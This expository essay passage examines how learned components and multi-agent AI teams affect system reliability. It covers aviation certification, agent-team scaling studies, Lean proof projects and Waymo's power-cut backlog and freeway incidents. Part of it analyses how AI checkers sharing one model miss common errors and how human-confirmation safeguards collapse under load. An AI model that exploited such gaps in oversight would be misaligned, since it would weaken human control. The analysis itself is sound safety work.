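Aviation authorities are still working out how to approve learned components. The established standard for airborne software, DO-178, expects engineers to trace a program's behaviour back to written requirements, which is hard with a network that takes pixels as input. Mavridou and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center say that DO-178 was not designed for such components but remains mandatory for the conventional safety-critical software around them. In November 2026, a joint working group of two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, was still developing a companion standard for AI.

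Meanwhile, European and US regulators have published concept papers and roadmaps. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, this guidance and the related research all place the learned component behind an independent monitor with firm limits and keep a human involved. They acknowledge that the documents differ in status and do not form a single certification system. Their company, MSBAI, builds systems of this kind, which gives them an interest in this reading.

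The FAA has been cautious about using AI in its own operations. In September 2026 it began using an AI system to help manage airspace, but air traffic controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. For now, a learned component in aviation is easiest to justify if the system would stay safe without it.

### Measured effects and analogies

Some researchers go further and argue that AI systems belong to the same family as insect colonies, cities and financial markets. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, list properties that AI shares with these complex systems and draw advice for regulators. They support some of the comparisons with measurements and others mainly with resemblance:

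| Topic | Effects that researchers have measured | Comparisons that go beyond the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Training error falls as a power of model size, data and computing | New abilities appear at a threshold, as when water freezes |
| Feedback | Training on AI-made data can make later models worse | AI that checks other AI could start dangerous self-reinforcing loops |
| Shared faults | Models that write insecure code also tend to give malicious advice, and one attack can work on several models | Failures could spread from AI into water and power systems, and back |

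The comparison with freezing water is weaker than it looks, because steady improvement in a skill can produce a sudden jump in test scores. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps, and successive models get each step right 80%, 90% and 99% of the time. They will complete the whole task about 1%, 12% and 82% of the time. A tester who sees only these final scores might conclude that a new ability had suddenly appeared. New abilities can still be hard to predict, as Kolt and colleagues say, but that alone does not show anything like a phase transition.

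If many products use the same underlying model, some of their failures will coincide, and the earlier formula for common-cause failure applies. Two such products are poor backups for each other, much like Ariane 5's two guidance units.

Kolt and colleagues recommend that regulators act before they fully understand a risk, and compare this to closing borders at the start of a pandemic. In a pandemic, officials can estimate how many people each patient infects, which is the λ of the branching model. Kolt and colleagues cite no such estimate for failures of AI systems. Their advice may still be sensible, but it rests more on the harm of acting late than on evidence that AI failures cascade.

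In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) complains that people often use "complexity" as just a label for difficulty or uncertainty. Paz argues that sorting AI systems into risk classes moves harm elsewhere instead of removing it, since companies might split up a product to avoid a strict category. This is plausible, but Paz offers no measurements of harm before and after a regulation to support it. Paz recommends simulating rules before adopting them, which could at least show which assumptions the argument depends on.

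### One network instead of many rules

Learned components can also make a system simpler. A program with 200 hand-written rules has 19,900 pairs of rules that might conflict, and the next rule would add 200 more. A single network trained on examples can replace all the rules, leaving engineers with one component to test and far fewer interfaces to maintain. For some tasks, such as recognising a pedestrian, nobody has managed to write a set of rules that works well. Farrell and colleagues describe a trade-off in which rule-based methods are usually easier to understand and verify, while learned ones handle large problems better.

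On Sinha and de Weck's measure, the replacement could look like a huge improvement if the network counts as one component. A single component with a score of at most 5 would replace two hundred simple rules with a score of 1 each, plus all their links. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) rejects this way of counting. It argues that a large model only appears to reduce interactions, because it combines a vast number of components, inputs and human decisions that are then counted as one component.

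A learned model can hide a decision made by its developers. One American healthcare model chose which patients should get extra care, and its developers used each patient's past medical costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients because of unequal access to care, so the model underestimated their needs. If the developers had written the rules by hand, somebody might have questioned one that treated cost as illness.

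Replacing 200 rules with a network saves engineers the work of keeping the rules consistent, and the network may well make fewer mistakes. But engineers can no longer look up why it made a particular mistake and correct only that. Structural complexity that they could see becomes epistemic complexity inside one component, so counting parts doesn't settle whether the system is simpler.

Designers can use learned components for some jobs and written rules for others. Farrell and colleagues describe a hospital triage system that applies rules written by clinicians, so that staff can check its reasoning, and leaves the final decision to a clinician. The underwater vehicle uses learned networks because it has to interpret sonar images.

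## Fleets and teams of AI agents

An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and reacts to the results. A programming agent might edit a file, run a test, and edit the file again because the test failed. Developers now combine agents into teams that split up a job, and companies run fleets of driverless cars that share software, roads and human helpers. Both increase the number of learned components in a system and add interactions between them.

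### Errors along a chain

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step job 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) if its errors are independent. If a second agent checks each step and catches nine errors in ten, and the first agent corrects those, only one step in 1,000 goes wrong and the job succeeds 98% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch any error. Suppose instead that both agents run on the same model, and half of the errors come from misunderstandings they share. The checker misses all of those and catches nine in ten of the rest, so 0.55% of steps still go wrong.

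| | No checker | One checker | Two checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers miss errors independently | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| All the agents share half of the errors | 82% | 90% | 90% |

A second checker is almost useless in the bottom row, for the same reason that a third identical unit adds little protection against common-cause failure.

When the steps of a job tend to fail together, the whole job succeeds more often than it would if they failed independently at the same rate. If an agent misreads the instructions in 1% of jobs, gets every step of those jobs wrong and makes no other mistakes, each step is right 99% of the time, and so is the whole job. A 20-step job with 99% reliable steps can succeed anywhere from 80% to 99% of the time, depending on how the errors coincide.

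### Teams against single agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how teams perform in practice. The latest version of their paper covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a set of tasks and one of five ways to organise the work:

- A single agent does everything.
- Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
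- Centralised agents get their assignments from a lead agent, which checks and combines the results.
- Decentralised agents discuss the task with one another in rounds.
- Hybrid teams have a lead agent but also allow some direct messages between the others.

The nine models were GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. All are well behind the best models of late 2026. Every arrangement got the same tools, instructions and total budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt.

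| Task | One agent's success rate | Best team, compared with one agent | Worst team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | Centralised, 81% better | Independent, 57% better |
| Finding information on websites | 32% | Decentralised, 9% better | Independent, 35% worse |
| Office work with many tools | 63% | Decentralised, 6% better | Independent, 11% worse |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | Independent, 2% better | Centralised, 19% worse |
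| Fixing software bugs | 52% | Hybrid, 2% worse | Independent, 15% worse |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | Hybrid, 39% worse | Independent, 70% worse |

Averaged over all the tasks and teams, the difference from a single agent was close to zero. The teams did well at financial analysis because the work splits naturally. One agent can read a company's filings while another looks at the news and a third looks at the company's operations. In Minecraft, a single agent crafts an item by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and combining them. A team might assign one agent to the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone can already see, leaving the third to do the only necessary work. With a fixed token budget, the more tokens agents use on messages, the fewer they have left for reasoning.

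Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a central checker. These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on records of the agents' work, and are not ratios of failure rates. Single agents failed at 53% of tasks, teams with a central checker at 54%, and independent teams at 63%, about 1.2 times the rate for single agents. The amplification factor by itself did not significantly predict success once the analysis allowed for other measures of coordination.

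The researchers also fitted a formula that predicts success from the model's general ability, the task and the way the team works. It explained only 37% of the variance in success rates on configurations not used to fit it, but it picked the best of the five arrangements in 87% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. Inaccurate predictions can still lead to the right choice because choosing the best arrangement requires only ranking them correctly. If the formula predicts 50% for one agent and 40% for a team, and the true rates are 70% and 60%, both predictions are 20 points too low, but the formula still picks the better option.

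The 87% applies to new configurations of familiar tasks, and the formula predicted success rates less accurately on a set of tasks that had not been used to fit it. A simpler formula that used only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36% of the variance. Adding the detailed measures of coordination raised that by about one percentage point.

Kim and colleagues' main practical rule is that a team rarely helps when one agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in the two tests that involved programming or the command line. But the statistical support is weaker than the researchers suggest. When they allowed for their data coming from only six sets of tasks, the evidence that extra agents help less on easier tasks was no longer significant. The clearest effect that remained significant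 was that, as expected, teams do better on tasks that are easier for one agent.

### How large a team should be

Larger teams need more conversation. Extrapolating from small teams, Kim and colleagues estimate that ten agents would need about 157 turns for a task that one agent finishes in seven. They conclude that on a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four has too little left for reasoning.

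Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents, all running a version of the Kimi K2 model, develop eight web applications. The number of tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members, then rose again. The researchers call this the most efficient size, but the total number of tokens kept rising as teams grew, so a single agent was cheapest. For example, if one agent uses 100,000 tokens and eight use 50,000 each, the number per agent halves but the total quadruples. The larger teams might still have been worth the money if they produced better applications, but the experiment measured only cost.

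Yan (2026) writes in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition, a company that develops programming agents, still sees little adoption of swarms in which all the agents write code at once. Such agents tend to make conflicting choices about style and edge cases. Cognition has had more success with teams in which several agents contribute ideas but only one writes code.

According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Treating an agent as a tool has much the same advantage as giving an ordinary module a clear interface.

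### Teams that write proofs

Much larger teams have nevertheless completed some enormous mathematics projects, rewriting known proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the largest of these projects, the formalization of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof takes up about 15,000 pages. Staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work required resolving 34 noteworthy differences from the published arguments.

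Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports a similar project in which a researcher and dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems, in 11 days. Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that a team of 1,000 agents later reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher directing the agents.

The second team had more agents and was about nine times as fast, but it also ran on a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first project. The comparison therefore does not show how much the extra agents helped.

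These successes do not contradict the results of Kim and colleagues, who asked how best to divide a small token budget. The proof teams had a job far too large for one agent to finish quickly. The first Fermat project used about 6 billion tokens, more than a million times the budget for one of Kim and colleagues' tasks. Proofs are also easy to divide among agents because mathematicians already break them into smaller statements.

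### How much the proof checker explains

Ordinary checking would not have been enough for a project of this size. Suppose the final theorem depends on all 29,500 intermediate theorems, and each has an independent 1% chance of containing an error. A checker that catches nine errors in ten would reduce this to 0.1%, but the whole proof would still have only about a 1 in 7 trillion chance of being right. For a 99% chance, only about one theorem in 3 million could still contain an error after checking.

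Lean's checker can meet such a standard because it tests each step against fixed logical rules and does not rely on the agents' understanding. An agent's mistake therefore usually wastes time rather than damaging the result.

The checker also makes the work easier to divide. Once a theorem has passed, other agents can use it without reading its proof, much as an engineer can rely on a component's contract. The first Fermat project used a platform designed around this idea. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform as a way for agents to build on one another's work and reuse existing results.

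Martin reports that even with a checker, early attempts at the Fermat proof failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Prove2Me solved this with a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller ones needed to prove it, so any agent could find a piece that was ready to work on. It also kept each statement and its proof in a separate file, which stopped agents from editing the same file.

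The team of 1,000 had a lead agent, 999 helpers and a shared database for claiming tasks and exchanging notes. Each agent had its own virtual machine. When 100 agents had shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Agents sharing a machine could interfere with one another even when they were working on unrelated theorems.

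Human preparation helped too. Mathematicians had already proved both theorems, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) shows the blueprint that Axiom's agents started from. The project lists 31 human contributors.

Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, describes a team of AI agents working on P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. In about twenty hours, the agents proved 457 smaller results in Lean, a proof checker, but Maier sees no sign that these brought an answer any closer. Twenty hours is very little time for such a problem, but the example shows that a checker can confirm that a result is correct without showing whether it is useful.

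As with proofs about software, someone also has to check that the formal statement is the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows all three numbers to be zero. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the results came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed it did. The statement of Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Lean cannot check that they match what group theorists mean.

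Large teams can also succeed without formal proofs. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The compiler cost about $20,000 to produce and can build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. Here too, a computer could automatically check whether the agents had reached the goal, although a compiler that builds Linux may still contain bugs that Linux does not trigger.

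The proof checker probably kept errors from overwhelming the larger teams. It does not explain their progress, since the teams that got lost had the same checker. Giving teams the same task and budget, with and without Lean's feedback, would measure the checker's contribution more directly.

### Waymo's fleet in a power cut

Human checkers are slower than Lean, and there may not be enough of them. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, found this out in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go.

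The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to worsen the traffic jams. Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

A simple model shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose human helpers can handle 10 requests a minute, requests arrive at random at a rate of a per minute, and each takes an average time T from arrival to answer. On average, aT requests are in the system, because that is how many arrive while one is being answered or waiting. A new request has to wait for all of these and then for its own answer, at an average of a tenth of a minute each:

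T = (aT + 1)/10, so T = 1/(10 − a)

The formula assumes that the time each request takes varies randomly, and that a request already in progress will take as long to finish, on average, as one that has just started.

| Requests per minute | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 minutes |
| 9 | 1 minute |
| 9.5 | 2 minutes |
| 9.9 | 10 minutes |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit |

If 1,000 cars each ask for help once every 200 minutes, they make 5 requests a minute and get answers in about 12 seconds. If a power cut makes each car ask once every 50 minutes, 20 requests arrive each minute, which is 10 more than can be answered. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a car that asks for help then will wait another half an hour. Even if the power came back at that moment, clearing the backlog would take an hour.

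Doubling the fleet to 2,000 cars without adding helpers would push requests to 10 a minute even without a power cut. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation rule early in its deployment and that the rule worked in smaller power cuts. A safeguard can therefore stop working as a fleet grows, even if each car drives as it did before.

Waiting cars can block one another, which the queue model leaves out because it treats requests as independent. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the power cut. Suppose a car that is blocking five others is 200th in a queue that moves at 10 requests a minute. All six cars are stuck for 20 minutes, even if helpers answer the other five first. Smith points out that clearing such a jam may require releasing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every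 car as independent.

Before Waymo explained what had happened, Smith also speculated that poor handling of the queue could make delays spiral. Waymo confirmed that there was a backlog, but not that delays spiraled. If stuck cars made further requests or caused other cars to make them, the jam could have outlasted the power cut, as in a metastable failure.

Waymo has since been giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests for help when helpers are busiest. It also removes some human checks, so whether it makes the fleet safer depends on how often those checks prevented mistakes.

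### Crashes and stoppages

Waymo's crash record is much better than pictures of the power cut might suggest. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. By those figures, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse.

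Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of those miles. That is a good reason not to treat 82% as a precise forecast, though the record still has some value. The crash rate also doesn't measure what went wrong in the power cut, since a car that stops in a junction for half an hour may block an ambulance without adding a crash to the record.

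On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on other streets. It said that nobody had been hurt and there had been no collisions.

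Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, then gradually resumed them from late July. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) adds that the company recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June. California's regulator said cars had kept entering construction zones despite the corrections.

A flaw in Waymo's software can affect every car that runs it. If a human driver misreads a row of traffic cones, taking that driver off the road may solve the problem. If a few Waymo cars make the same mistake because of a software flaw, a regulator has little reason to stop only those cars until the flaw is fixed, because the others run the same software. Waymo can correct them all with one update, which is an advantage over retraining thousands of drivers.

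California will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Construction crews rearrange cones and barriers all the time, so no test can include every layout the cars will meet.
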